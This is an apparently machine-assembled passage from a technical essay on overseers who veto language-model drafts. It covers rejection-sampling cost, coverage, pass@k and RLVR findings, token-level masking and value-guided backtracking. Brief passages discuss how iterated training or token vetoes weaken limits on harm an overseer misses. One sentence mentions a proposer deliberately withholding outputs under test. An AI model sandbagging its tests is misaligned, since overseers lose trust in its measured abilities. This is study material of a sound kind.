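| 0.0000000007 | 1.4 billion | 4.2 billion | 2,700 years |

An average over many requests can hide how many drafts are needed, just as it can hide a large shift in the output. Suppose the checker approves only one draft in 1,000 for one customer in 100, and every draft for the rest. Dividing one by the average acceptance rate gives 1.01 drafts per email, but the true average is 11, and nearly all of those drafts are for that one customer. If the checker would never approve a draft for that customer, the system would keep generating drafts until it reached its limit on attempts.

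### Long outputs

The last row of the table looks far-fetched, but a long task gets there easily. Suppose the assistant has to produce something in 200 steps, such as a long calculation. Each step is acceptable with probability 0.9, whatever happened in the others, and the overseer approves the result only if all 200 steps are acceptable. The acceptance rate is 0.9 to the power of 200, or about 7 in 10 billion, so the overseer should expect to go through 1.4 billion drafts. An editor could take the first draft and correct about 20 steps. (Vetoing each step as it appears also avoids most of the cost, when the overseer can judge steps separately.)

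Small improvements in the proposer greatly reduce the average number of drafts needed. If each step is acceptable with probability 0.95, the average falls to about 28,500, and at 0.99 it falls to 7.5. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training gives models new abilities, calls this exponential decay of success the "Multiplicative Barrier".

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If they cluster in the same drafts, the same error rate per step can lead to far fewer rejections. In the extreme case, one draft in ten is wrong at every step and the other nine are right throughout. Each step is acceptable 90 per cent of the time, and the overseer approves nine drafts in ten. An operator can't work out the number of drafts needed from the error rate per step alone, so it is better to measure how often whole drafts pass.

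### Coverage

The cost depends on *coverage*, which is how much probability the proposer already gives to the outputs the overseer wants. For an overseer who only sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, coverage is just the acceptance rate. For an overseer who also wants a particular mix of acceptable outputs, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this coefficient:

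C = Σ target(x) · [ target(x) / base(x) ]

C is the average, over outputs drawn from the target distribution, of how many times likelier each output is under the target than under the base. A low C means good coverage. If the target is the base distribution restricted to approved outputs, every ratio is 1/a, so C is also 1/a. For the shop that wanted half its replies warm and half curt, the ratios are 2.5 and 0.83, and C is 1.67. If the target includes any output the proposer never writes, C is infinite.

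Coverage matters even to someone with unlimited drafts, if the scores used to judge them contain errors. Let e² be the average squared error of the scores on the proposer's ordinary outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of selection, there are cases in which the released output falls short of the target's quality by at least

¼ · √(C · e²)

With a typical error of 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.025 when C is 100 and 0.25 when C is 10,000. It can be this large because testing the scores on ordinary drafts reveals little about their accuracy on rare ones. All the error could fall in the small region that contains the wanted outputs, where it would barely show up in the test. This is a worst case, but drawing more drafts does not remove it.

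### Why the cost is exponential in the divergence

If the overseer accepts a fraction *a* of drafts and the system redraws after each veto, the KL divergence is ln(1/*a*), so the average number of drafts is exactly e^KL. Each extra nat multiplies that number by about 2.7. For other targets, the relationship is approximate. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the target's and the proposer's probabilities, so outputs typical of the target make up roughly 1/e^KL of the proposer's drafts, and a system has to generate about e^KL drafts before it can expect to see one.

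Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a precise version for a related task, *importance sampling*, which estimates an average under one distribution by weighting draws from another. A sample of e^(KL + t) is enough and a sample of e^(KL − t) is too small, once t is large compared with the usual fluctuations in the logarithm of the ratio. People often quote only the e^KL part, but as *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out, the theorem is more precise than the threshold in the 2015 paper's abstract.

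The fluctuations can matter a lot. Suppose the overseer of the 200-step task only wants to halve the error rate, from 10 per cent of steps to 5 per cent. The KL divergence is 3.3 nats, which gives an estimate of about 28 drafts, but the logarithm of the ratio typically varies by 2.3 nats, a factor of ten in either direction. Matching the target exactly, by approving drafts at random with the right probabilities, takes about 50,000 drafts on average, compared with 1.4 billion to remove every error.

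Estimating an average is also easier than picking one output to release. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) studies the second problem. The system draws n outputs and selects one, whose distribution must be within ε of the target, meaning that no event's probability is off by more than ε. The paper shows that the n that suffices grows roughly like e^(KL/ε), and that for some targets no selection rule can do much better.

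The example of the editor who replaced one draft in 100 with a one-in-a-billion email shows why dividing by ε matters. A veto can get within 1 per cent of the editor's behaviour by approving everything, but to send the favourite email even half as often as the editor does, the system would need about five million drafts for every customer. The divergence is only 0.15 nats, so without dividing by ε the estimate would be e^0.15, or about 1.16 drafts. With ε at 0.01, e^(KL/ε) is between three and four million, which is the right order of magnitude.

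### Is anything strictly unreachable?

Some outputs have a probability of exactly zero. If the software always takes the most probable token, for example, only one text is possible for a given prompt. A common setting called *top-p* keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 per cent, and sets the rest to zero. Another setting, the *temperature*, makes rare tokens rarer when it is below 1. At 0.6, a one-in-1,000 token falls to roughly one in 100,000 before rescaling. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both settings, with those values, to test what a model can achieve through repeated sampling. An operator can loosen such settings, but the same researchers found that their base model became less coherent and did worse at temperatures above 1.

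Without cut-offs of this kind, a language model gives every string some probability. A patient enough overseer will therefore eventually see any text, so nothing is out of a veto's reach in principle. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that such a model would solve every problem given unlimited samples, and Yue and colleagues add that picking tokens at random would too. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random picking would produce a given 300-token email only once in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ tries.

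If an assistant gets each of 200 steps right with probability 0.7, it produces a flawless draft about once in 10³¹ tries. A system that had generated a billion drafts a second since the Big Bang would have produced only about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. So even a fairly ordinary task can require more drafts than any overseer could review if the assistant is mediocre. The objection that a patient enough overseer could eventually get any possible output is mathematically correct, but it makes almost no difference to what an overseer can achieve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that every permitted answer has positive probability, but many correct ones are "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

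Experiments therefore can't show that an output is impossible, only that it is rare. If n independent drafts contain no success, the success rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 256 failures that means below about 1.2 per cent, and after 16,384 failures, the largest budget that Wu and colleagues used, below 0.02 per cent. (A proposer that deliberately withholds an output is a separate problem, because its record under test may not match its behaviour later.)

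### What repeated sampling has found

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It shows what an overseer who makes no mistakes could get from k attempts.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a programming model, a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt at each bug and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. None of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any of those programming problems in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training included less code.

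More recent experiments on small models show the same rise. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, report these figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it):

| Problem set | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (school competitions) | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
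| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 28.5% | 61.4% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath (undergraduate science) | 24.4% | 61.9% | 80.9% |
| AIME 2025 (a hard US competition) | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |

These curves keep rising because problems differ so much. A problem with a 10 per cent success rate is almost certain to fall within 50 attempts, after which more attempts add nothing. One with a 0.1 per cent rate needs thousands. When success rates spread over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts brings in another batch of problems. Brown and colleagues could fit most of their curves with the formula

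share solved ≈ exp(−c · k^(−b))

where c and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the task.

With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, and an overseer who checks only the final answer would approve it. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that their base model could solve in a set of school arithmetic questions, and for five of the six hardest it could solve in AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case. But one of the solutions they picked to print as correct contains two errors of 100 that cancel out. It reaches the right answer, that 73 residents of a town own all four of certain items, after adding four numbers to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracting 805 instead of 905.

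Some problems that a model can't solve by repeated sampling are only moderately hard for people. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, searched a pool of 53,682 competition problems for ones that small models can't solve this way. They ended up with 41 that eleven base models each failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. GPT-5 rated how hard the 41 would be for humans on a ten-point scale, and none scored above 6.5. At least one of two stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, had solved each problem within two attempts. An overseer limited to vetoes can therefore get some acceptable outputs by switching to a better proposer, even when a thousand more rejections wouldn't produce them.

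### Does training on approved outputs reach further?

A developer can also improve the proposer by training it on the overseer's decisions. The most studied method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Like a veto, each mark is only a yes or a no. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether RLVR gives models abilities that the original model would not have shown in any number of attempts.

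Yue and colleagues argue that it doesn't. They compared original models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with trained versions, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem the trained versions won. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the originals caught up and then passed them. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter original solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version did when both had 128 attempts. The researchers also ran their own training, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed it over time. These are the results on the training problems:

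| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On problems not used in training, the model's success rate after training rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent with one attempt, but fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent with 256 attempts. A perfect overseer that rejected every wrong answer among 256 drafts from the untrained model would therefore have got more than twice as many right answers as the trained model did with one attempt. On AIME 2024, another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, while the same model before training had solved those 19 and four more.

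Wu and colleagues counted the questions that models gained and lost the ability to solve after training, allowing up to 16,384 attempts at each. One heavily trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that the original model never had, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Losses exceeded gains in all eight comparisons. There were exceptions on single tasks. On a graph-colouring puzzle, for example, a trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

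Chen and colleagues reply that a falling total doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. In a common set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If even one is right, the success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost surely solve the problem. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256 and only concentrates the model on fewer approaches, which hurts it on other problems. Of 265 problems that their original model had failed 256 times each, the model could solve 70 early in training. By the end it could solve 38, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the original could.

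Some of the gains are noise, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If a problem's success rate stayed the same and only one attempt succeeded across two batches of 256, that success would fall in the second batch half the time. Five successes would all fall in the second batch only 3 per cent of the time. Of the 70 early gains, 43 were based on a single correct attempt and only three on five or more. The losses are better supported, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct attempts before training.

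Their stronger evidence comes from training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The model received nothing but rejections, yet its pass@256 rose above the original's on the harder tests. Lowering the probability of common wrong answers raises the probability of every other answer, including right answers that were too rare to show up. The method they built on this idea brought modest gains. It matched or slightly beat the original on three sets of problems, and on AIME 2025 the score rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is three more problems out of 30, in a single training run.

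Far larger expansions come from showing a model text that it would not have written. In *distillation*, a model learns to imitate solutions from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model scored well above its original at every number of attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested trained models on problems that their original versions had failed 1,024 times. Four models trained with reinforcement learning solved between 5 and 21 per cent of these problems, and two distilled models solved 59 and 66 per cent. The models and training set-ups differed, so these results don't compare the two methods directly. Some of the smaller gains may also be luck, since a model that failed 1,024 times might succeed in the next 1,024. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. A teacher gives guidance on problems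 near or beyond the model's limit, and reinforcement learning then consolidates what the model picked up. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the original model's.

In the terms used here, distillation is rewriting applied to training, because someone else supplies the output. The evidence suggests that yes-or-no training can bring a few new problems within reach, that the standard recipes lose more problems than they gain, and that supplying better text works much better than rejecting bad text. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is consistent with this, finding that training changed models' final outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original.

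### Several rounds of rejection and training

If the shop's assistant learns to match the approved emails exactly, training makes each of them 1/a times as likely, as redrawing does. Repeating this with the same checker changes nothing, because every draft now passes. But a stricter checker can start from the new assistant. If the checker approves a share a₁ of drafts in the first round, a₂ in the second and so on, an output that passes every round ends up

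1 / (a₁ · a₂ · a₃ · …)

times as likely as it was at the start. Nine rounds at 10 per cent multiply its probability by a billion, at an average cost of only ten drafts per approval in each round.

This works for the one-in-a-billion email only if training generalises, so that learning from emails a bit more like the wanted one makes the wanted one more likely too. A shop that saves 1,000 approved emails per round will almost certainly not see the wanted email in the early rounds, so training can't copy it then.

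The 200-step task shows how powerful this can be. Suppose the overseer can count mistakes, and in the first round approves drafts with at most 14. That is 9.3 per cent of them, and they contain 12.7 mistakes on average. If the proposer learned only to match those drafts, flawless ones would become about 11 times likelier. Suppose instead that it learns a general habit of making 12.7 mistakes per 200 steps, still independent of one another. Flawless drafts then become about 2,800 times likelier. Two more rounds, each with a stricter limit, give this:

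| Round | Mistakes allowed | Drafts approved | Steps wrong after training | Flawless drafts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10% | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 14 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 1 in 510,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.6% | 3.5% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5% | 1.3% | 1 in 13 |

If 1,000 approved drafts per round are enough to train on, the whole process takes about 34,000 drafts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives a similar account of real training, in which practice on solvable problems makes the separate steps more reliable until previously unsolvable problems become solvable. This figure of 34,000 depends on the overseer being able to tell a draft with 14 mistakes from one with 20. An overseer who can recognise only a flawless draft would reject everything in round one, leaving no approved drafts to train on.

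This also weakens the limit on hidden harm. With exact matching, three rounds at 10 per cent approval can make a fault the overseer misses up to 1,000 times as common, so anyone relying on the 1/a limit has to count every round since someone last checked the proposer's own rate of harm. If the training generalises, the limit no longer applies, because the model may learn a habit from the approved drafts that makes some outputs far more than 1/a times as likely.

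Unlike plain redrawing, real training can also make a model lose solutions from round to round. Wu and colleagues followed one model through 300 training steps on olympiad problems. Compared with the original model, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained five and lost 61 at step 300. One cause is that the sample can miss rare correct approaches. If a correct approach appears in one attempt out of 1,000, eight attempts will miss it 99 per cent of the time, and training will strengthen whatever did appear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a worse case, in which training locks the model into a wrong approach before it has ever sampled the rare correct one.

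### Abandoning bad drafts early

The filters in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* abandon a draft at its first certain fault, so each rejection takes less work, but the number of rejections stays the same. In the 200-step task with a 10 per cent error rate, the first mistake comes after ten steps on average, and stopping there cuts the work from about 280 billion steps to 14 billion. The system still goes through 1.4 billion drafts, and the approved outputs have the same probabilities as before.

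That holds only if every abandoned draft would have failed anyway. If the software abandons drafts that merely look unpromising, it also loses the ones that would have recovered. For example, a checker that ended drafts at the first absurdity would have discarded the solution about the town's residents, which arrived at a negative number of people, started again, reached the equation 900 = 1,924, started again, and then gave the right answer.

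## Vetoing each token or step

Suppose a text takes 50 steps to write, and at each step the proposer has a 50% chance of writing something acceptable, whatever came before. If the overseer judges only finished texts, it approves one draft in 2⁵⁰, so the system needs about 10¹⁵ drafts on average. If the overseer judges each step as it is written, the system needs an average of two attempts per step, or 100 in all. The system keeps each accepted step, so a veto discards one step instead of a whole draft, and the attempts needed for each step add up instead of multiplying.

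An overseer can also rule on blocks of several steps:

| Steps per verdict | Draws per approved block | Steps written in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51,200 |
| 25 | 34 million | 1.7 billion |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe the contrast with two coverage coefficients. Both compare the base distribution with a target, which here is the base distribution restricted to acceptable texts. The sequence-level coefficient looks at whole texts, and the action-level coefficient looks at one step at a time:

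C_seq = the largest value of target(text) / base(text)

C_act = the largest value of target(next step | text so far) / base(next step | text so far)

The number of drafts needed when rejecting whole texts grows with C_seq, the smallest M that works in the lottery method described earlier. Rejecting individual steps takes about C_act draws per step, or roughly C_act × H draws for a text of H steps. C_act is never larger than C_seq and can be far smaller. In the 50-step example, C_act is 2 and C_seq is 2⁵⁰.

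The saving depends on being able to judge a step before the rest of the text exists. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods with the same computing budget. In one, a scoring model approved or rejected short segments of a reply, and the other was best-of-n with about ten full drafts. GPT-4.1 then judged both against ordinary replies. Vetoing segments had the higher win rate in 10 of 18 comparisons and the lower one in 8, and no gap was larger than 3.2 percentage points. Vetoing segments may have gained so little because scoring models often learn from complete texts and can misjudge fragments.

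When each step is a single token, the overseer is nearly always a program, since even a 300-token email needs at least 300 verdicts. The usual method is *masking*, in which the program checks every token in the vocabulary, sets the probability of the invalid ones to zero, rescales the rest and samples from them. It can instead sample a token first, check only that one, and resample if it is invalid. Both methods give the same probabilities, but masking may be slower because a vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens.

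*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) speeds up redrawing by striking out each rejected token so it can't come up again. If the valid tokens have total probability Z, plain redrawing takes 1/Z draws on average. With striking out, an invalid token x turns up before any valid one with probability base(x) / [base(x) + Z], so an invalid token adds much time only if it is about as likely as all the valid ones together. For example, if one invalid token has a probability of 99 per cent and the rest are valid, plain redrawing takes 100 draws on average and striking out takes about two. In the paper's tests, the program typically checked two or three tokens per position. On a pattern-matching task it took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 for masking.

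### When a veto becomes authorship

An overseer that can veto each token can make the model produce any text to which the model gives some probability, by rejecting every token except the next one in that text. This may be slow, because the overseer has to wait for the model to propose each token.

Vetoing token by token may not be very slow. A token with probability p takes 1/p draws on average, and the total is the sum over the tokens. Suppose the email that the assistant would write once in a billion tries has 300 tokens. If its improbability is spread evenly over them, each token has a probability of 0.93, and the overseer gets the whole email with about 21 rejections. If one token accounts for all the improbability, that token takes a billion draws on average, or at most about 100,000 if the software prevents rejected tokens from being drawn again. An email in which every token has a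 one-in-ten chance would turn up once in 10³⁰⁰ drafts, but it takes only 3,000 token draws on average.

This counts as rewriting under the earlier test of whether the proposer put forward the released output in full, because the proposer put forward each token but never the whole email. Suppose a shop gave its checker only a veto because edits can introduce mistakes. A token veto of this kind would not protect the shop, since the checker could still spell out any mistake they liked.

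The method works only if the overseer already knows the answer. Someone who can recognise a correct proof but couldn't write one doesn't know which first word leads to one, and so can't tell which tokens to reject. They can still veto finished proofs and wait for a correct one. Token vetoes therefore give the overseer a great deal of control over the output, but the overseer still depends on the proposer for any solution it couldn't have written itself.

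In intermediate cases, the overseer has no fixed text in mind but does have preferences about each token. In the forum post *An explanation for every token*, one language model (text-davinci-003) offers likely next tokens, and a stronger one (GPT-4) picks one and explains the choice. Asked for the capital of France, GPT-4 chose "Paris" from the list. It is hard to say which model wrote the answer, because GPT-4 made every choice and could probably have produced most texts, but only from the tokens it was offered. According to the post, the model offering tokens would probably be the more powerful one in a more realistic set-up, and the weaker model would often be unable to tell which token to pick.

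#### What happens to the limit on hidden harm

When a system redraws whole texts, no text becomes more than 1/a times likelier, and 1/a is also the average number of drafts. A big shift therefore takes many drafts, and anyone monitoring compute use would notice it. With token vetoes, a big shift can take few draws. In the 50-step example, 100 draws make every acceptable text 10¹⁵ times likelier, including any that do damage the overseer can't see. The KL divergence is 34.7 nats, more than the 20.7 nats for the editor who replaced every draft with the one-in-a-billion email.

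An operator can restore a limit by capping the number of rejections per text. Suppose the cap is one, and a redraw uses the same probabilities as the original draw. A given 300-token email can then be produced with no rejection, or with one rejection at any of 300 positions. Each of these 301 ways has at most the email's base probability, so the email becomes at most 301 times as likely as it was without vetoes. A cap of two raises that limit to 45,451 times, and a cap of five raises it to about 21 billion, so only a very low cap restricts the overseer much.

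Ruling out rejected tokens undoes even this. If the assistant gave a token a probability of 99.9 per cent, rejecting that token once makes each alternative 1,000 times more likely.

### Blocking tokens differs from rejecting texts

Most token vetoes are less ambitious than this. A program blocks a token only if no acceptable text could follow it. This does not give the same result as drawing whole texts and discarding the unacceptable ones.

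Suppose an assistant opens half its emails with "Great" and half with "Sorry". Of the emails that open with "Great", 1 per cent decline the refund, and of those that open with "Sorry", 99 per cent do. A checker who rejects whole emails approves half of the drafts, and the share of approved emails that open with "Great" is

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1 per cent

A program that blocks tokens doesn't block "Great", because an acceptable email can still follow. Half the emails therefore open with "Great", and the program then blocks every token that would complete a promise. Many customers will read "Great news about your boots" and then a refusal.

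Blocking tokens preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at each position, while rejecting whole texts preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) uses an even smaller example to prove that the two methods can give different results. In that example, a first token has a probability of 40 per cent under blocking and 6.25 per cent when whole texts are rejected.

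The two methods also differ in KL divergence. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats masking as a projection that, at each position, moves the model's probabilities to the closest distribution, in KL divergence, that contains only valid tokens. But making the smallest change at each step doesn't always produce the smallest change overall. If everything after the opening word counts as one step, blocking shifts the distribution of the assistant's emails by 0.5 × ln 100 + 0.5 × ln(1/0.99), or 2.31 nats. Redrawing whole emails also prevents the assistant from ever sending a promise, but shifts the distribution by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

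In practice, the difference between blocking tokens and discarding invalid strings varies a lot. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured it for *grammars*, which are formal rules for what counts as a valid text. The paper used total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the model Qwen3-8B and short strings of balanced brackets, the difference was 0.996. For small sets of valid texts in JSON, a format for structured data, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. With permissive rules it can be close to zero.

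The brackets also show where the distortion comes from. An opening bracket is nearly always allowed, but it requires a closing one later, which the model may be unlikely to produce. Blocking doesn't account for that, so its strings averaged 5.85 characters, while the model's own valid strings averaged 2.77.

### Dead ends

At worst, a permitted token leaves no good way to continue the text. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a model that must write a sentence with no word longer than five letters. It gets as far as "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. It can't finish the word "mortgage", and "mortg" is not a word. The program can only force a space and have the model continue after the broken word.

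A text can also stay valid at every step and never finish. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps opening braces in a JSON text. Each brace is allowed because it could be closed later, but the text reaches its length limit before the model closes them all.

Some dead ends are harder to spot because every token passes its check and the finished text is valid. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that would most likely write "great" or "huge", both of which the grammar forbids. The model only weakly favors any of the permitted words. It picks "real", and the most likely permitted continuation gives "real disaster", when the right answer was "major success".

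An overseer can also create dead ends by rejecting good steps. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) notes that when a yes-or-no checker judges a chain of reasoning, wrongly rejecting a correct step can lead the system to answer "I don't know" unnecessarily.

A system that redraws whole texts escapes from dead ends because it starts again. Lipkin and colleagues compared the approaches directly. They blocked invalid tokens while writing a single text, and separately drew ten whole drafts and discarded the invalid ones. They also tested a corrected form of token blocking, which works on five texts side by side. When a text reaches a point where valid tokens are rare, the program tends to drop it and continue with copies of a more promising one. (The general method is called *sequential Monte Carlo*.) The figures are accuracy in per cent, except that molecules get a score for resemblance to drugs:

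| Task | No veto | Block tokens | Discard whole drafts | Block tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| JSON texts | 68.3 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 90.3 |
| Stating a robot's goal | 3.2 | 18 | 20.5 | 52.8 |
| Molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 56.8 |
| Pattern matching | 57.0 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 99.0 |

Discarding whole drafts did better than plain token blocking on the first three tasks, although it used ten drafts and took more time. On molecules and patterns, the check permitted a token only if some valid text could still follow, so there were fewer traps, and token blocking did at least as well as discarding drafts. The correction improved on plain token blocking in the first three tasks, especially in stating a robot's goal, but made almost no difference on molecules and patterns.

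### The value that would remove the distortion

The distortion has an exact remedy. For any unfinished text, let V be the probability that the proposer, continuing freely, would end up with an acceptable whole. The correct probability of each next token is then proportional to

base(token | text so far) × V(text so far + token)

In the email example, V is 0.01 after "Great" and 0.99 after "Sorry", which gives the correct probabilities of 1 per cent and 99 per cent. An overseer who knows V can approve each token with a probability proportional to its V. The finished texts then have exactly the probabilities that whole-text rejection would give them, but producing them takes much less work, in an amount set by C_act. Nie and colleagues call V the "future validity" and prove that plain blocking is exact only when all the permitted tokens have the same V.

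V depends on every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Nie and colleagues prove that computing V exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems where even finding one solution may be infeasible. This is true even for a model that picks every token uniformly at random. For such a model, V is the number of valid texts divided by the number of all texts, so computing V would let us count the valid texts, which is already known to be #P-hard.

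An overseer can instead estimate V by letting the model finish the text several times and counting how often the result is acceptable. But Qwen3-8B produces a valid bracket string by itself only about once in ten million tries, so the overseer would need about ten million completions from the start of the text to see one success. When acceptable outputs are rare, estimating V takes the computation that token vetoes seemed to save.

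For easier cases the estimates can be good. Nie and colleagues used a toy model of brackets, for which they could compute V exactly, to compare several methods:

| Estimate of V | Total variation from the correct distribution | Extra model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain blocking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| Cheap one-step look-ahead | 0.359 | 0 |
| True one-step look-ahead | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 4 trial completions | 0.047 | 43 |
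| 8 trial completions | 0.018 | 86 |
| Exact V, computed in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

The last 0.014 is presumably sampling noise, since exact V leaves no error to correct. A short look-ahead can make the distortion worse, as the one-step method did on three JSON grammars, because a single token there can change everything that may follow.

### How small errors build up

In practice V usually comes from a model trained to predict it, and the model makes errors. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even small errors can ruin a long text. In their example, the proposer picks among three tokens, a, b and c, with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. By symmetry, acceptable texts should contain a and b equally often. Suppose the model overestimates V slightly, by a factor of 1 + ε, whenever the latest token is an a.

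If ε is 0.1, each token is an a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 per cent. A text of 100 tokens then has 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, but the count typically varies by about 5 by chance, so the bias is hard to detect. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.19. A text of 10,000 tokens has 5,238 a's on average instead of 5,000, and the count typically varies by only about 50. The total variation distance rises to about 0.98, and the system almost never produces a typical acceptable text. In general, the error grows like ε√H until it reaches its maximum.

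In the other example, the estimate is accurate but arrives one token late, so it assesses the text as it stood before the latest token. All candidates for the next token then get the same estimate, and the system samples from the base distribution as if there were no overseer. By the time the estimate reflects a bad token, the system has already committed to it. An overseer who could delete that token would still be able to use the estimate.

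### Going back

This is the idea behind *VGB* (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose. The system keeps an unfinished text and at each turn either adds a token or deletes the last one, at random, with these weights:

- weight for adding a token = base(token | text so far) × estimated V(text so far + token)
- weight for deleting the last token = estimated V(text so far)

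So a text tends to shrink when its possible continuations have poor prospects and grow when they have good ones. The system does nothing on half the turns, which keeps the process from settling into a regular cycle. The design generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989 for counting problems. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is itself a special case of a family of random processes that can return to earlier points.

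Errors in the estimates affect how long the process takes, but they needn't bias the finished texts. In the long run the system moves between any text and its one-token extension equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to base(extension) × estimated V(extension). A finished text has only one neighbour, the same text without its last token, so the time spent at a finished text depends only on its base probability and its own V. That V needs no estimating because it is the overseer's verdict, 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.

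The emails show this even if the overseer can't look ahead at all and sets V to 1 after both "Great" and "Sorry". After "Great", the weight for going back is 1 and the total weight for going on is 0.01, so the system deletes the word 99 per cent of the time. After "Sorry", the weights are 1 and 0.99, so it goes back only about half the time. If the system runs for a long time, 1 per cent of the finished emails it visits open with "Great", which is the correct share. If it stops at the first finished email, the figure is about 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under plain blocking.

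For long texts the estimates have to be reasonably good, or the process takes too long. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth and the final verdicts are exact, about H² turns bring the distribution of finished texts close to the target. The system may be in the middle of a text when it stops, so it may need on the order of H attempts, or H³ turns in all. A refinement reduces the total to about H². For H = 50 steps, ignoring constant factors, that is between 2,500 and 125,000 turns, compared with 100 draws for an overseer who can judge every step perfectly and 10¹⁵ drafts for one who can judge only the end. If the estimates are good only on average, the guarantee is weaker. VGB still gives most of the target's typical texts a reasonable share of their proper probability, but the overall distribution can differ from the target.

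The experimental results mostly match the theory, although the systems are small. On the task with a, b and c, using estimates from a trained model, VGB stayed closer to the correct distribution than ruling on each token once, and its advantage grew with length. Rohatgi and colleagues also had a small language model write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini tended to rate VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from plain blocking, and a larger language model gave them higher probability. When the task was to write tests for a Python function, VGB matched the correct spread of test lengths better but was no better on the types of data used or the number of distinct tests. Most of these benefits required extra computing time.

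*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) later extended this approach beyond text to systems that generate continuous data by gradually removing noise. When the intermediate judgements had larger errors, the process had to return to a finished sample more times but reached about the same accuracy, while the output of several competing methods stayed distorted.

### Cheaper corrections for grammars

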